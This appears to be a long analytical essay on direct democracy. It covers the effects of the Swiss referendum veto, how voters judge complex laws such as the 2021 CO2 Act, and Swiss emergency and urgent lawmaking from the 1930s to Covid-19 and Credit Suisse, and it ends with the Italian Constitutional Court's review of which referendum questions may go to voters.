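Switzerland adopted only 10% of the changes proposed in Wagner's survey questions within four years, compared with 13% in a similar study of Sweden, 27% in the Netherlands, 32% in the United States and 59% in Germany. These figures seem to favour the critics, but the surveys asked about different proposals. Some of the foreign studies relied on commercial polls, which tend to cover subjects already high on the political agenda and therefore closer to a decision.

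Even a proposal with 80% support had only a 36% chance of adoption within four years. Fear of losing a referendum can hardly explain this, because voters would almost certainly have upheld such a law. Parliament may never have taken up the idea, or that period may have been too short for drafting, consultation and debate. The threat of a referendum could still have contributed indirectly by encouraging lawmakers to negotiate longer, even over popular reforms.

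The veto has not stopped parliament from legislating either. According to Sciarini and Tresch, the number of acts that citizens could challenge rose from 205 in the 1950s to 544 between 2001 and 2010, though parliament might have passed more without the threat of a vote.

Kübler goes further than most in arguing that Switzerland is stable and prosperous partly because of direct democracy. He cites research by Markus Freitag and Adrian Vatter showing that cantons with more extensive direct democracy have higher incomes and growth. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that referendums ruin an economy, but much weaker evidence that they cause growth, because prosperous cantons may differ from others in many ways.

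Defeats at the ballot have clearly delayed individual reforms. After voters first rejected them, railway nationalisation took just over six years to win approval and electronic identity took four and a half. Supporters of the veto can argue that such delays give parliament a chance to correct its mistakes, while critics can reply that citizens go without a useful service in the meantime. To settle the argument, researchers would have to value both the improvement in the law and the years lost, and people who disagreed about the original law would probably disagree about those values too.

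## How do Swiss voters judge complicated laws?

A popular veto can correct parliament's mistakes only if voters have a fair idea of what a law would do. That was difficult on 13 June 2021, when the Swiss voted on the CO2 Act, a complete revision of the country's main climate law. The act's 87 articles, many of them technical, took up 40 pages of the official booklet. Schaub and Bühlmann point out that the whole booklet ran to more than 140 pages because voters had four other questions to decide that day.

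The Federal Council, parliament and most parties supported the act, and it was popular at first, but 51.6% voted against it. Two committees had fought it for opposite reasons. According to Swissvotes, opponents on the right argued that it would burden rural people who depend on their cars, and that Switzerland's emissions were too small to affect the global climate. A left-wing committee argued that it would hit the poorest households, barely touch big companies and the financial sector, and do far too little for the environment. In a survey of 3,054 eligible voters, opponents objected to the cost, but 46% of them wanted stronger action against climate change (Swissinfo's *Strong turnout influenced rejection of key environmental law*).

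Many voters also misjudged the cost. A University of St.Gallen survey of 757 voters found that most overestimated the planned tax on flights and didn't know that people would get money back. These mistakes concerned the act's main effects on household budgets, not obscure provisions.

### What voters have to go on

All eligible voters receive the booklet by post with their ballot papers. The law has required it since 1978, and the Federal Chancellery must keep it short, objective and transparent (Hessami 2016, *How do voters react to complex choices in a direct democracy?*). The booklet usually describes each proposal in two or three pages, and includes both sides' arguments, the official recommendations and the full legal text. A voter can learn the main points of an 87-article act without reading the articles, but has to trust the officials who chose those points.

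Voters also follow the news, see advertisements, and talk to friends and relatives. Personal experience helps with some subjects more than others. In a chapter of Schaub and Bühlmann's book, Thomas Milic contrasts a proposal for four car-free Sundays a year, which almost anyone could judge, with a complex reform of company taxes.

A voter who has no time to study a law can follow a cue, voting "yes" or "no" because a source they trust, such as a party or the Federal Council, recommends it. Voters can also weigh the arguments by comparing what the law would do with what they want. Many people do some of both, for instance by reading the arguments and then trusting a party to know which ones are true.

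Voters rejected the CO2 Act even though the Radicals and the Centre, the successor to the Christian Democrats, both recommended a "yes". Only 37% of Radical supporters and 47% of Centre supporters voted for it, Swissinfo reports. When voters accepted a different climate law in June 2023, 66% of Radical supporters and 64% of Centre supporters voted "yes".

### How well do voters understand what they decide?

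After each national vote, pollsters ask a sample of eligible voters what the proposals were about and why they voted as they did. Milic used these surveys and official results to score 139 votes between 2000 and 2016 on four measures:

- the share of voters who could say what the proposal was about
- the share who gave a reason related to its content, which excludes answers such as "it's a good thing" or "I followed the Federal Council"
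- the share who voted "correctly", meaning in line with their own views on the arguments from the campaign
- the share who did not leave the ballot paper blank

Milic calculated the overall score as the geometric mean of the four figures, multiplying them and taking the fourth root. For example, shares of 90%, 80%, 85% and 98% give a score of 88. Actual votes scored between 60.6 and 95.5 out of 100. At least 39% of voters therefore fell short on one or more of the measures in the lowest-scoring vote, while at least 83% did well on each measure in the highest-scoring one.

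These scores are only rough. Some respondents can guess what a proposal was about because the interviewer has just read out its title. Others follow a party and then repeat its slogan, which counts as a reason related to the content, so the surveys detect cue-following only when respondents admit to it. The measure of "correct" voting has a similar weakness, because people may agree with an argument after the vote to justify their choice.

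In the surveys on optional referendums that Hessami analysed, covering 1981 to 2010, Swiss voters said in 39% of answers that it was rather hard to judge how a proposal would affect them personally.

### Five questions on one day

Holding several votes on the same day could lead to worse decisions because voters may get tired, or because they may turn out for one question and answer the others without much thought. Milic found more support for the second explanation. Scores were typically about five points higher for the proposal with the highest turnout of the day, which he calls the "locomotive", than for the rest. The gap was still two or three points after he allowed for complexity, turnout and the intensity of the campaign. Whether voters had two questions to answer or five made little difference, which is evidence against the tiredness explanation.

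People who vote on one question nearly always vote on the others too, so a popular subject can change the electorate for everything else on the ballot. In June 2021, two initiatives against pesticides drew many rural voters to the polls, and turnout reached almost 60%. The polling institute gfs.bern concluded in *VOX-Analyse Juni 2021* (2021) that the initiatives contributed to the defeat of the CO2 Act on the same ballot. Keller (2021) reached the same conclusion in *The CO2 law is also rejected because of the strong mobilisation* after comparing results across all Swiss municipalities.

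Milic considers this possible but unproven, since nobody knows how the act would have fared on its own. Even if the explanation is right, these voters weren't necessarily ignorant of the act. It was the most discussed of the five proposals, and people who depend on their cars had good reason to take an interest in it.

### Whose advice do voters follow?

In *Bounded Rationality and Voting Decisions*, Stadelmann and Torgler (2012) examined whether voters rely more on parliament when they have more to decide. They collected the cantons' results for 555 decisions between 1848 and 2009. The table shows how often a majority in a canton voted "yes".

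| | Parliament recommended "no" | Parliament recommended "yes" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote that day | 17.8% | 60.4% | 42.7 points |
| Several votes that day | 12.3% | 65.4% | 53.1 points |

The 43-point difference on days with one vote doesn't prove that parliament influences voters, because parliament may recommend what they already want. The difference grows by about 10 points when voters have several questions to answer, which is stronger evidence of influence. On those days, results also followed parliament's advice more closely for proposals that didn't have the day's highest turnout. This fits Milic's finding that voters pay most attention to the proposal that draws the most people to vote.

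However, proposals voted on alone may differ from those that share a ballot. The Federal Council has some freedom to choose the dates. If it tends to schedule the most disputed proposals alone, parliament's advice will seem to matter less on those days.

Individual politicians may influence voters too, but this is hard to measure because people elect politicians who share their views. In *Decision-Makers as Decision-Shapers*, Kläy, Eichenberger and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by studying close elections to the National Council. In each canton, they identified the candidate who narrowly won a seat and the one who narrowly missed out, then looked at later referendums and initiatives on which the two disagreed. Luck largely decides such close races, so cantons where a proposal's supporter won should otherwise resemble those where its opponent won.

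Having the supporter in parliament instead of the opponent raised the canton's "yes" share by about 8.7 percentage points. Turnout didn't change, which suggests that the politicians changed people's minds rather than bringing more of their own supporters to the polls. The effect was clear for proposals that voters found complicated and close to zero for simpler ones, as we would expect if voters use politicians' positions as cues.

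This is a surprisingly large effect for one politician, given that the largest canton has 36 members in the National Council. The estimate applies only to close races, and it ranges from 5.6 to about 21 points depending on how close a race has to be to count. Kläy and colleagues used 748 cantonal results, but these depend on fewer elections, because the same winner counts in repeated votes over four years and the 26 cantons held only eight elections each in this period. Their explanation also led them to expect that cues would matter most on subjects that voters considered unimportant, but the effect was larger on important ones. The study is good evidence that politicians influence complicated votes, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

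### Do unsure voters choose the status quo?

Hessami tested the common assumption that voters who don't understand a proposal will vote to keep things as they are. The study covered 153 mandatory and optional referendums held between 1978 and 2010, and used the official booklets to count how many subjects each proposal covered. A 1984 motorway toll counted as one subject, while a 1987 health insurance law that won 28.7% of the vote counted as twelve, including hospital costs and maternity benefits.

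Support for a proposal rose with the number of subjects it covered, up to about seven, and then fell. For optional referendums, Hessami's figures imply that an act with seven subjects wins about 15 points more than a similar act with one, and about 10 points more than one with twelve. Hessami's explanation is that each new subject can win over another group of voters but also makes the whole act harder to judge. The surveys support the first part of this explanation, since acts with more subjects attracted supporters with more varied political views, at least up to seven subjects. The fall after seven is less certain, because only 14 of the optional referendums covered more than that.

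People who found it hard to judge how a proposal would affect them were more likely to abstain, and more likely to vote "no" if they did vote. Hessami estimates the differences at about 26 and 14 percentage points. These figures are probably too high, because the same calculation implies that each step up a four-level scale of political interest reduces abstention by 48 points, so moving from the lowest level to the highest would reduce it by more than 100. Confusion may not explain all the "no" votes, because someone who already dislikes a law has a reason to call it hard to understand.

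Honest mistakes can defeat a law even if nobody favours the status quo for its own sake. Suppose 60 out of 100 voters would gain 10 francs a month from a law and the other 40 would lose 50. If all of them know how the law would affect them, it passes by 60 votes to 40. Now suppose the text is so complicated that people misjudge the effect on them by up to 30 francs in either direction, with every error equally likely. The 40 losers still know they would lose, but a third of the winners think they would lose too, so the law fails by 60 votes to 40.

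Hessami takes this argument from the economists Eichenberger and Serna, but the same errors can also help a law pass. If 60 voters would lose 10 francs and 40 would gain 50, the errors turn a 60–40 defeat into a 60–40 victory. In both examples, they help the minority with more at stake. They protect the status quo only if most laws on the ballot would benefit a majority, which Hessami considers plausible in Switzerland.

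Stadelmann and Torgler's figures are also evidence against a general preference for the status quo. When voters faced several questions, the cantons accepted parliament's own proposals more often, even though a "yes" usually meant changing the law. Unsure voters have a reason to accept a change if they trust the authorities and to refuse it if they don't. *The young people in the supporting role* (Keller 2021) reports that the farming initiatives of June 2021 drew many people to the polls who had little trust in the Federal Council. These voters were unlikely to accept a complicated law on its advice.

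Doubt therefore probably costs a law some votes, but usually not enough to defeat it, since most challenged acts survive.

### Would non-voters have decided differently?

Slightly fewer than half of eligible voters take part in an average Swiss vote, and people with less education vote much less often than others. However, fewer than a fifth never vote, and about two-thirds vote on some occasions but not others.

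Until 1999, the post-vote surveys also asked non-voters how they would have voted. *Direct Democracy and Representative Government* (Leininger 2016) includes a chapter, co-written with Lea Heyne, that uses these answers to estimate what most eligible citizens wanted in 148 referendums and initiatives from 1981 to 1999, and compares the estimates with the actual results.

The result went against the majority of citizens in about 11 of the 148 votes. In about four of these, the government agreed with the majority, so citizens would have been better represented without a vote. In about 27 other cases, voters overruled the government and most citizens agreed with the result. By this measure, popular votes corrected the government far more often than they went against the public.

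The non-voters' answers are weak evidence, though. Interviewers questioned them after the vote and gave them only a proposal's title. Almost a quarter of all respondents had no opinion, and Leininger and Heyne left them out. Non-voters might also have reached a different view if they had followed the campaign.

Leininger and Heyne acknowledge that their data probably understate the effect of turnout, and other research they cite suggests a larger effect. When the canton of Vaud made voting compulsory, support for left-wing positions rose by about 80% from its earlier level. A study of 60 national votes in the 1980s found that six would have gone the other way if everyone had voted. But higher turnout doesn't always help the left, and it didn't help the supporters of the CO2 Act.

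### What can campaign money do?

Economiesuisse's 90% win rate is weak evidence of the effect of money, since many of its campaigns might have succeeded anyway. Better evidence has been hard to get because campaigns have had to disclose their funding only since 2024, as Kläy and colleagues note. Researchers have mostly counted newspaper advertisements instead, which are a poor measure of spending on posters, leaflets or online campaigns.

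Advertising can help voters as well as mislead them. Milic found that voters made better decisions after intense campaigns, even after controlling for the proposal's complexity and turnout. People pick up information from an intense campaign without looking for it, and they infer from its intensity that the subject matters. But Milic measured the total number of advertisements, so his result doesn't show that voters benefit when one side can afford far more of them than the other.

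Campaigns can also spend money on making a law's effects harder to judge, using material that Eichenberger and Serna called "dirty information". In the example of the 100 voters, opponents would only have to make people less certain about a gain of 10 francs, without persuading anyone that the law was bad. A climate tax that pays money back to the public may be vulnerable to this tactic, because supporters have to explain both the tax and the refund. The St.Gallen survey found the kind of mistakes that such a campaign would produce, but it doesn't show that the campaign caused them.

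### What does a yes-or-no vote require?

In June 2021, Swiss voters had to decide only whether the CO2 Act as a whole would be better than the existing law, not design a climate policy or rank several alternatives. To decide, they needed to know the act's main effects, what would stay in force if it failed, and which of the people advising them shared their aims. They could do this without reading most of the act's 87 articles, as long as someone with similar views had read them and would point out any that mattered.

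Predicting what would follow a "no" was harder. Some opponents who wanted stronger climate action may have thought the act too weak. As in Moser's pollution example, such voters should accept even a small improvement, unless they expect parliament to offer something better soon. Others may have wanted a strong climate policy but objected to who would pay for this one, and for them a "no" made sense even if they expected no better bill. Voters could not have known in 2021 that they would vote on another climate law two years later.

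Voters also can't give their reasons on a ballot paper. "No" votes from people who thought the CO2 Act too strict counted the same as those from people who thought it too weak. Parliament needed a survey to learn that almost half of the act's opponents wanted a stronger climate policy.

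## When can Swiss authorities act without waiting for a vote?

Swiss voters decided on the CO2 Act before it could take effect. In a crisis, the authorities may not want to wait for a vote, and they have used three ways to make law sooner. Parliament can pass an urgent federal act, which takes effect at once and may face a popular vote later. The Federal Council can issue an emergency ordinance, which voters can't challenge. In both world wars, parliament gave the Federal Council "full powers", the authority to legislate by ordinance on almost anything.

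Today's Swiss constitution provides for urgent acts in Article 165 and for emergency ordinances in Articles 184 and 185. Article 184 covers the country's interests abroad, and Article 185 covers existing or imminent threats of serious disruption to public order or security. The earlier full powers had no basis in the text of the constitution in force at the time.

### Urgent decrees in the 1930s

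The 1874 constitution exempted urgent decrees from the optional referendum but didn't define urgency. A simple majority in each chamber could therefore call a decree urgent, put it into force immediately and rule out a vote.

Rielle (2010), in *Umstrittene Dringlichkeitspraxis bleibt bestehen*, counts 151 urgent decrees between 1919 and 1939, 92 of them from 1929 through 1933. Parliament used them for taxes, farm protection, aid to industry and measures against unemployment. It had good reason to avoid the ballot during the Depression, when referendum challenges were stalling ordinary lawmaking and even the support of the main parties didn't guarantee a majority.

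Parliament also had a legal motive, because many of the crisis measures deliberately violated the constitution's guarantee of freedom of trade. To pass them properly, parliament would have had to amend the constitution and win a double majority. The constitutional lawyer Walther Burckhardt (1938) wrote in *Krisis der Verfassung* that the Swiss wanted to reform their political and economic constitution but didn't know how. He argued that the more inadequate the constitution was, the more readily the authorities would resort to emergency law.

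Linder and Mueller credit the urgent decrees with helping Switzerland overcome the economic crisis. But Rielle notes that business associations and trade unions often shaped the decrees. The organisations best able to force a referendum could still influence them, while people outside those organisations had lost the chance to vote them down.

Discontent led to five popular initiatives. Voters rejected the first, from the Communist Party, in February 1938, with 15.2% in favour. It would have abolished the urgency clause but let parliament exempt laws "in the interest of the working people" from a vote. A broader alliance, including trade unions and the Social Democrats, collected more than 300,000 signatures for an initiative that would have required a two-thirds majority for urgent decrees and limited them to three years.

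The alliance withdrew its initiative in favour of a milder version from parliament, which 69.1% of voters accepted in January 1939 (Rielle 2010, *Ein kleiner Schritt zurück zur direkten Demokratie*). An urgent decree now needed an end date and the support of a majority of all members of each chamber, present or absent. The new clause still expressly ruled out a popular vote.

### Full powers in wartime

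On 30 August 1939, two days before the Second World War began, parliament gave the Federal Council unlimited authority to make law. The arrangement followed that of August 1914 but added some supervision. According to Kley (2015), in *Mit Macht durch den Krieg*, the government had to report every six months, and parliament then decided whether the government's measures should remain in force. Each chamber also set up a standing committee to deal with these powers, open only to members considered reliable.

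Linder and Mueller report that the Federal Council issued some 1,800 emergency ordinances between 1939 and 1945, while parliament passed only about 220 laws and ordinances. This ratio of about eight to one is a crude measure of who made the law, because a minor rule on food supply counts as much as a major tax, but it leaves little doubt that lawmaking had moved to the Federal Council.

The Federal Council even used its full powers to introduce a measure that voters had rejected. On 1 December 1940, 55.7% voted against compulsory military training for young men before they joined the army. Exactly a year later, the Federal Council issued an ordinance on the same training (Kley and Seferovic 2013, *Die Korrektur von negativen Volksentscheiden*). It also used its wartime authority to put the clocks forward in the summers of 1941 and 1942, long before farmers defeated daylight saving time in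 a referendum.

Forty-two public figures, including the theologian Karl Barth, protested in an open letter to the government in May 1942. They cited the training ordinance as evidence that the government had exceeded its powers. The government's lawyers wrote internally that this accusation rested on a misunderstanding or a distortion of the facts. They conceded some excesses but argued that emergency decrees didn't endanger democracy, because they were temporary.

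The Zurich law professor Zaccaria Giacometti accepted that war concentrates power in a few hands, but argued that the government's wartime full powers were illegal because nothing in the constitution allowed them. In his view, only a constitutional amendment could have authorized them. Most other legal writers at the time assumed that the government's ordinances were valid.

Emergency law outlasted both world wars by years, which counts against the lawyers' assurance that it is temporary. In the First World War, parliament gained a right to veto new emergency laws only in April 1919, and the government's full powers ended in late 1921, three years after the fighting. Even then, existing decrees stayed in force for as long as the government thought them necessary, according to the historian Oliver Schneider. The full powers from the Second World War formally ended in 1952, seven years after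 the war.

### The "Return to Direct Democracy"

In July 1946 the Ligue vaudoise, a right-wing, business-friendly group from French-speaking Switzerland, submitted two popular initiatives for a "Return to Direct Democracy". One would rewrite the urgency clause, and the other would abolish the full powers and all existing urgent decrees. The Federal Council put both aside until 1948, saying they were not particularly urgent.

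Parliament overwhelmingly rejected the new urgency clause, by 110 votes to 13 in the National Council and 19 to 1 in the Council of States. The major parties, the farmers' union and the trade union federation also opposed it (Rielle 2010, *Erfolgreiche Initiative setzt den Dringlichkeitskompetenzen des Parlaments Grenzen*). The farmers' union warned that demagogues could paralyse the government, while the trade unions feared losing recent social reforms in referendums. Supporters accused the government of using emergency law to favour certain industries over consumers.

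During the campaign, many regional branches of the big parties broke with their national leaders. On 11 September 1949 the initiative passed by 280,755 votes to 272,599 (50.7%) and by 12½ cantonal votes to 9½ (Bundesrat, 1949). A shift of about 4,100 votes would have reversed the popular majority. The Ligue vaudoise withdrew its other initiative in 1951 in return for a compromise.

After 1949, parliament could still put an urgent law into force at once, but opponents could now force a vote on it. If they did, the law would expire a year after parliament passed it unless voters had approved it by then. Linder and Mueller conclude that urgent laws have since only suspended direct democracy, for a year at most. The initiative that changed the urgency clause did not let citizens vote on the Federal Council's ordinances.

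### What lapses, and when?

Today's rules for urgent acts closely follow the 1949 text. They depend on how long an act is to last and whether the constitution gives the federal government authority over its subject.

| Measure | Popular vote | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent act lasting a year or less | None | On its own end date |
| Longer urgent act with a constitutional basis | If 50,000 voters or eight cantons request one | After one year if a vote is requested and voters haven't approved it; otherwise on its own end date |
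| Longer urgent act without a constitutional basis | Always, with a double majority | After one year unless voters and cantons have approved it |
| Emergency ordinance under Article 185 | None | After six months unless the Federal Council has sent parliament a draft to replace it |

Suppose parliament passes an urgent three-year act on 1 March, the constitution covers its subject, and opponents collect enough signatures to force a vote. If voters approve the act by the following 1 March, it can run for the full three years. If they reject it in November, it normally stays in force until March and then lapses. Parliament can't renew a rejected act as urgent, but it can pass similar rules through the ordinary procedure, which lets opponents seek a referendum before the rules take effect.

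The table also shows a gap in the protection that voters won in 1949. Parliament can avoid a vote by limiting an urgent act to one year, even if the act has no constitutional basis. Opponents also cannot ask a court to decide whether a federal act was truly urgent. However, the Federal Supreme Court can review that question for urgent cantonal laws, as Schmid and Herzog (2021) point out in *Dringliche Gesetzgebung auf dem Prüfstand*.

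The six-month limit on emergency ordinances is also loose, because the Federal Council only has to submit a draft to parliament by then, not get it passed. The draft can be for a parliamentary ordinance, which voters can't challenge either. The Federal Council opposed allowing this in 2010, partly because the constitution requires important rules to take the form of a federal act, but parliament adopted the option anyway.

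### Three votes on the Covid-19 Act

The Federal Council responded to the first wave of Covid-19 with ordinances, some based on the Epidemics Act and others directly on Article 185. In September 2020 parliament passed the urgent Covid-19 Act to give many of these measures a basis in ordinary law. The Friends of the Constitution forced a vote on the act with hardly any support from political parties. On 13 June 2021, almost nine months after it passed, 60.2% voted to keep it.

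By that June, parliament had already amended the act twice, so the text in the official booklet differed from the law in force. Nobody knew for certain how a "no" vote would have affected the amendments. Schmid and Herzog argue that the whole act, including the amendments, should have lapsed after a "no" vote, because most of the amendments made no sense without the original. Parliament amended the act again five days after the vote.

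The Friends of the Constitution and their allies then challenged the amendments of March 2021, collecting 187,239 signatures in about three weeks. The Covid-19 Act itself had made this easier by temporarily letting referendum committees submit signatures without certificates of voting rights, and only 5,401 of the signatures came with one. Voters upheld the amendments on 28 November 2021 with about 62% in favour, and upheld a later extension of the act by almost the same margin on 18 June 2023.

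If voters had said "no" in November 2021, the amendments would have lapsed on 19 March 2022. These included the legal basis for the Covid certificate, which showed that its holder had been vaccinated, had tested negative or had recovered. But the Federal Council had regulated the certificate's use within Switzerland mainly by ordinance under the Epidemics Act, so experts disagreed about whether a "no" would have ended that use. A "no" would also have ended an expansion of financial aid that few people opposed.

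Because of the delay allowed by Article 165, a vote on a short measure can have almost no effect. In late 2021 the Federal Council asked parliament to extend many provisions to the end of 2022. Schmid and Herzog calculated that a "no" vote would have shortened the extension by only a few weeks, because the rejected rules would still have lasted a year. It would, however, have prevented another urgent extension.

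The Covid-19 Act also left many important decisions to the Federal Council. Most of its articles authorised the Council to issue ordinances, and some allowed these to depart from existing laws. Schmid and Herzog considered this constitutionally very questionable, though the law professors Georg Müller and René Rhinow defended it. Voters who approved the act therefore approved broad powers as well as particular rules, and couldn't challenge the resulting ordinances by referendum.

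Swiss voters rarely reject an urgent act. By Schmid and Herzog's count, they rejected one of the 19 put to them between 1949 and June 2021, or 5.3%, compared with 35.1% of all measures challenged by optional referendum in that period. This fits the Venice Commission's view that voters are more willing to oppose a law they haven't yet seen in operation. But parliament may reserve urgent acts for crises in which most people want it to act, so the figures are weak evidence that voters accept these acts because they are already in force.

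### The takeover of Credit Suisse

On Sunday 19 March 2023 the Federal Council announced that UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, would take over its failing rival, Credit Suisse. An emergency ordinance based on Articles 184 and 185 allowed the banks to merge without asking their shareholders and gave them access to state-backed loans. The financial regulator, Finma, also wiped out Credit Suisse bonds worth about 16 billion francs.

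Voters could not challenge the ordinance, and Parliament could do little either. In April the National Council refused to approve the state's financial commitments, but this had no legal effect because a small parliamentary committee had already approved them.

Investors and bankers who lost money could go to court because Swiss judges can review ordinances, although they must apply federal acts. In October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court overturned Finma's decision on Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds. *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse’s AT1 debt* (Clancy and Wilkes, 2025) explained that the ruling might or might not leave UBS with billions in liabilities.

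The Federal Supreme Court has been more favourable to the government. It dismissed a claim for damages against the state and upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue (Feller and Frey, *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*, 2026). In October 2026 it ruled that the finance ministry had lawfully cut or cancelled bonuses for Credit Suisse's top three levels of management (*Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut*, 2026), overturning a lower court's decision. The dispute over the bonds was still undecided later that month (Bilanz, *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni*, 2026).

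These cases show that courts have some control over emergency ordinances, but they are a poor substitute for a referendum. Courts can decide whether the government acted lawfully and whether someone deserves compensation, but a citizen who objected only that creating one giant bank was unwise had no grounds to sue.

Reform has so far focused on the balance between government and parliament. In 2023 parliament adopted new rules to strengthen its own role in a crisis, and the justice minister was then reluctant to go further so soon. In June 2024 the Federal Council published a report on the use and limits of emergency law. According to Karin Frick's summary in a chronicle of Swiss politics, the Council defended emergency law as necessary to keep the country able to act, but acknowledged that it shifts power away from parliament and the cantons.

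### Is it worth acting first and voting later?

Authorities have the strongest case for acting before a vote when waiting would make a later decision pointless. The Credit Suisse rescue could not have waited for the 100 days of signature collection, let alone for a vote.

Fast lawmaking can also work well outside a banking crisis. In a discussion published in the Schweizerische Gesellschaft für Parlamentsfragen's *Jahresversammlung der SGP 2023 im Appenzellerland* (2023), Beat Flach of the National Council said that emergency legislation had kept companies alive during the pandemic at a cost of about 30 billion francs. He added that slow lawmaking does not guarantee good laws, since parliament had spent decades on rising health costs without solving the problem.

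Flach also admitted that important questions go unasked more often when parliament hurries. He recalled having four hours to comment on a change to the law on debt and bankruptcy. Daniel Fässler of the Council of States worried that even ordinary bills now moved too fast for the cantons to give a proper opinion. Groups that might force a referendum also have too little time to respond properly, and lawmakers learn little from their rushed replies about which concessions would prevent a challenge.

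Extending Moser's pollution example shows when a later vote still restrains parliament. If the old limit is 20, the median voter wants 40 and parliament wants 80, parliament can get only 60 through the ordinary procedure. If it passes 80 as an urgent act, the median voter should still reject it a year later.

But suppose companies have spent the year installing new equipment, and the median voter counts the waste of going back as a loss of 25 points. This voter now loses 45 points by returning to 20 (20 for the distance from 40, plus 25 for the waste), but only 40 by keeping 80. The voter therefore accepts a limit they would have refused before it took effect. A parliament that foresees this has no reason to compromise on 60.

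A later vote is therefore most useful for measures that are easy to undo, such as requiring a certificate to enter a restaurant. It is much less useful once the state has spent the money or companies have reorganised around the new rules. An end date has the same weakness. For example, the Credit Suisse merger was permanent even though the constitution required the ordinance to be temporary.

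## Which questions does the Italian Constitutional Court allow?

In Switzerland, an emergency can delay a popular vote or rule it out, but Italian judges can stop a vote even in normal times, after campaigners have collected the required signatures. The judges check each request twice before it reaches the ballot.

### Two checks

Before the Constitutional Court rules, the central office for the referendum, a panel at the Court of Cassation, counts the valid signatures and checks that the targeted act has the force of law and is still in force. In 1977, for example, the office found that parliament had already replaced one article of a public order law, so it removed that article from the question.

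The Constitutional Court then decides whether the question may go to voters, a step called the admissibility review. The campaigners and the government can both submit arguments. A constitutional law of 1953 gave the Court this job, which the constitution hadn't assigned to anyone. The jurist Leopoldo Elia called this power a "poisoned fruit", according to *E pur si muove!* (Giorgilli, 2025), a review of recent Italian books on referendums.

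In its earliest rulings the Court kept closely to the exclusions in Article 75 of the constitution, such as tax and budget laws, but it still had to interpret them. In 1978 it held that a law on public funding for political parties was not a budget law merely because it involved spending. *Limiti al referendum abrogativo*, a text from the Italian training organisation CNOS-FAP, quotes the Court taking a broader approach in 1995. The Court said that because the constitution doesn't define budget laws, their meaning depends on what such laws have become over time. On that reading, the exclusion can grow when parliament changes how it budgets.

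### The judgment of 1978

In June 1977 campaigners requested eight referendums. Government lawyers asked the Constitutional Court to refuse seven of them. In *Sentenza 16/1978*, the Court refused four and set out limits that Article 75 doesn't mention.

One question would have repealed all or part of 97 articles of the criminal code, covering life imprisonment, state secrets, strikes, blasphemy, obscene publications and many other subjects. By the Court's reasoning, a voter who opposed life imprisonment but wanted to keep the law on state secrets would have to vote "yes" and sacrifice a law they valued, abstain, or vote "no" and lose the chance of another referendum on life imprisonment for at least five years.

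The campaigners replied that voters could reject a badly drafted question. The Court answered that sovereignty belongs to the people, not to the promoters, who may not make voters give a single answer to unrelated questions. Life imprisonment went to the ballot as a separate question in 1981, so in that case the rule made campaigners split their request but didn't prevent the vote.

The Court also refused a question on the Lateran Pacts, Italy's 1929 agreements with the Holy See, because the constitution protects them by name. It refused one on the peacetime military criminal code because the code's 433 articles were too varied, and one on the military courts because the constitution provides for them.

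The four questions the Court admitted concerned party funding, psychiatric hospitals, the parliamentary commission that investigated ministers, and the public order law. This law covered matters ranging from bail to officials' use of weapons, but the Court found a common purpose in its provisions, which parliament had passed to deal with a crisis of public order and political crime.

### What a question has to satisfy

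Later judges kept the limits of 1978 and added to them. These are the main tests, each with a question that failed it.

| Test | What it means | A question that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneity | Everything the question would repeal shares a principle that voters can accept or reject with one answer | 97 articles of the criminal code (1978) |
| Clarity | Voters can tell what they would repeal, and for what purpose | Regional autonomy (2025) |
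| Protected rank | The target is not the constitution or a law with similar protection against repeal | Lateran Pacts (1978) |
| Fixed content | The target is not an ordinary law whose core the constitution dictates | Military courts (1978) |
| Constitutional necessity | Repeal would not disable a body or principle that the constitution guarantees | The whole electoral law (2012) |

The last two tests differ in how much freedom the constitution leaves parliament. Parliament cannot change the core of a law whose content the constitution fixes, but it can choose among many versions of a constitutionally necessary law, as long as some law on the subject exists.

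In 1978 the Court refused to bar a referendum on a law merely because the constitution made such a law necessary. Government lawyers had argued that voters could not repeal the law on the commission that investigated ministers, because the constitution required such a commission. The Court replied that parliament could fill the gap with a different law, and could use the delay of up to 60 days before a repeal takes effect to do so. Later judges adopted the limit that the Court had rejected. Two of the scholars whom Giorgilli reviews regard the difference between "fixed" and "necessary" laws as a mere formality that makes rulings harder to predict.

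The Court has also extended the clarity requirement, so it can reject a question that leaves in force other provisions that would defeat its purpose. Promoters therefore have reason to include every related provision, but the more they include, the harder it becomes to show that all of them share one principle. Guarnier (2025), in *L’omogeneità normativa nella giurisprudenza costituzionale in materia di referendum abrogativo*, a study for the Court's research service, warns that these demands can put opposing pressures on promoters, who can't know beforehand which will prove decisive.

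### An electoral law has to keep working

Italy must be able to elect a parliament at any time. The Court therefore allows a question on an electoral law only if the text left after the repeal could be used immediately, without amendment by parliament.

A request to repeal the whole electoral law failed this test in the Corte costituzionale's *Judgment No. 13 of 2012* (2012). The Court held that repeal would have left Italy without an operative electoral law, because striking down the current law would not bring back the one it had replaced.

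Campaigners who want to change the electoral system must therefore delete selected words and leave a complete system behind, and the Court limits how far such editing can go. In 2020 it rejected a question that also edited a power parliament had given the government to implement a cut in the number of members of parliament. After the deletions, the government could have used that power to implement the referendum's electoral system as well. The Corte costituzionale (2020) considered this an excessive manipulation of the original text.

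### How often does the Court refuse?

Between 1970 and 1993 the Court rejected about a third of all requests, by Papadopoulos's count. In 2005 it admitted four of five questions on assisted reproduction (Azzariti 2005, *Il “modello” della sentenza n. 16 del 1978*). It admitted five of eight questions in 2022 and five of six in 2025.

The Court refused five of the 19 questions it reviewed in 2005, 2022 and 2025. That doesn't prove it has become more lenient, because the figure omits other rounds, including those of 1997 and 2000. The count also gives every question the same weight, although in both 2022 and 2025 the Court refused a question that had attracted exceptional public attention.

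### The refusals of 2022

Article 579 of the criminal code sets a prison term of six to fifteen years for killing a person with that person's consent. The Luca Coscioni Association, which campaigns for legal euthanasia, collected 1.2 million signatures for a referendum on the article, according to FIRSTonline's *Referendum eutanasia bocciato*. The question would have deleted the prison term and other parts of the article (Corte costituzionale, *Sentenza 50/2022*).

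The remaining text would have punished such a killing only in limited cases, for example when the victim was a minor. It would not have required the person who died to be ill, or a doctor to be involved. The Court refused the question because the constitution demands a minimum protection of human life, especially for weak and vulnerable people.

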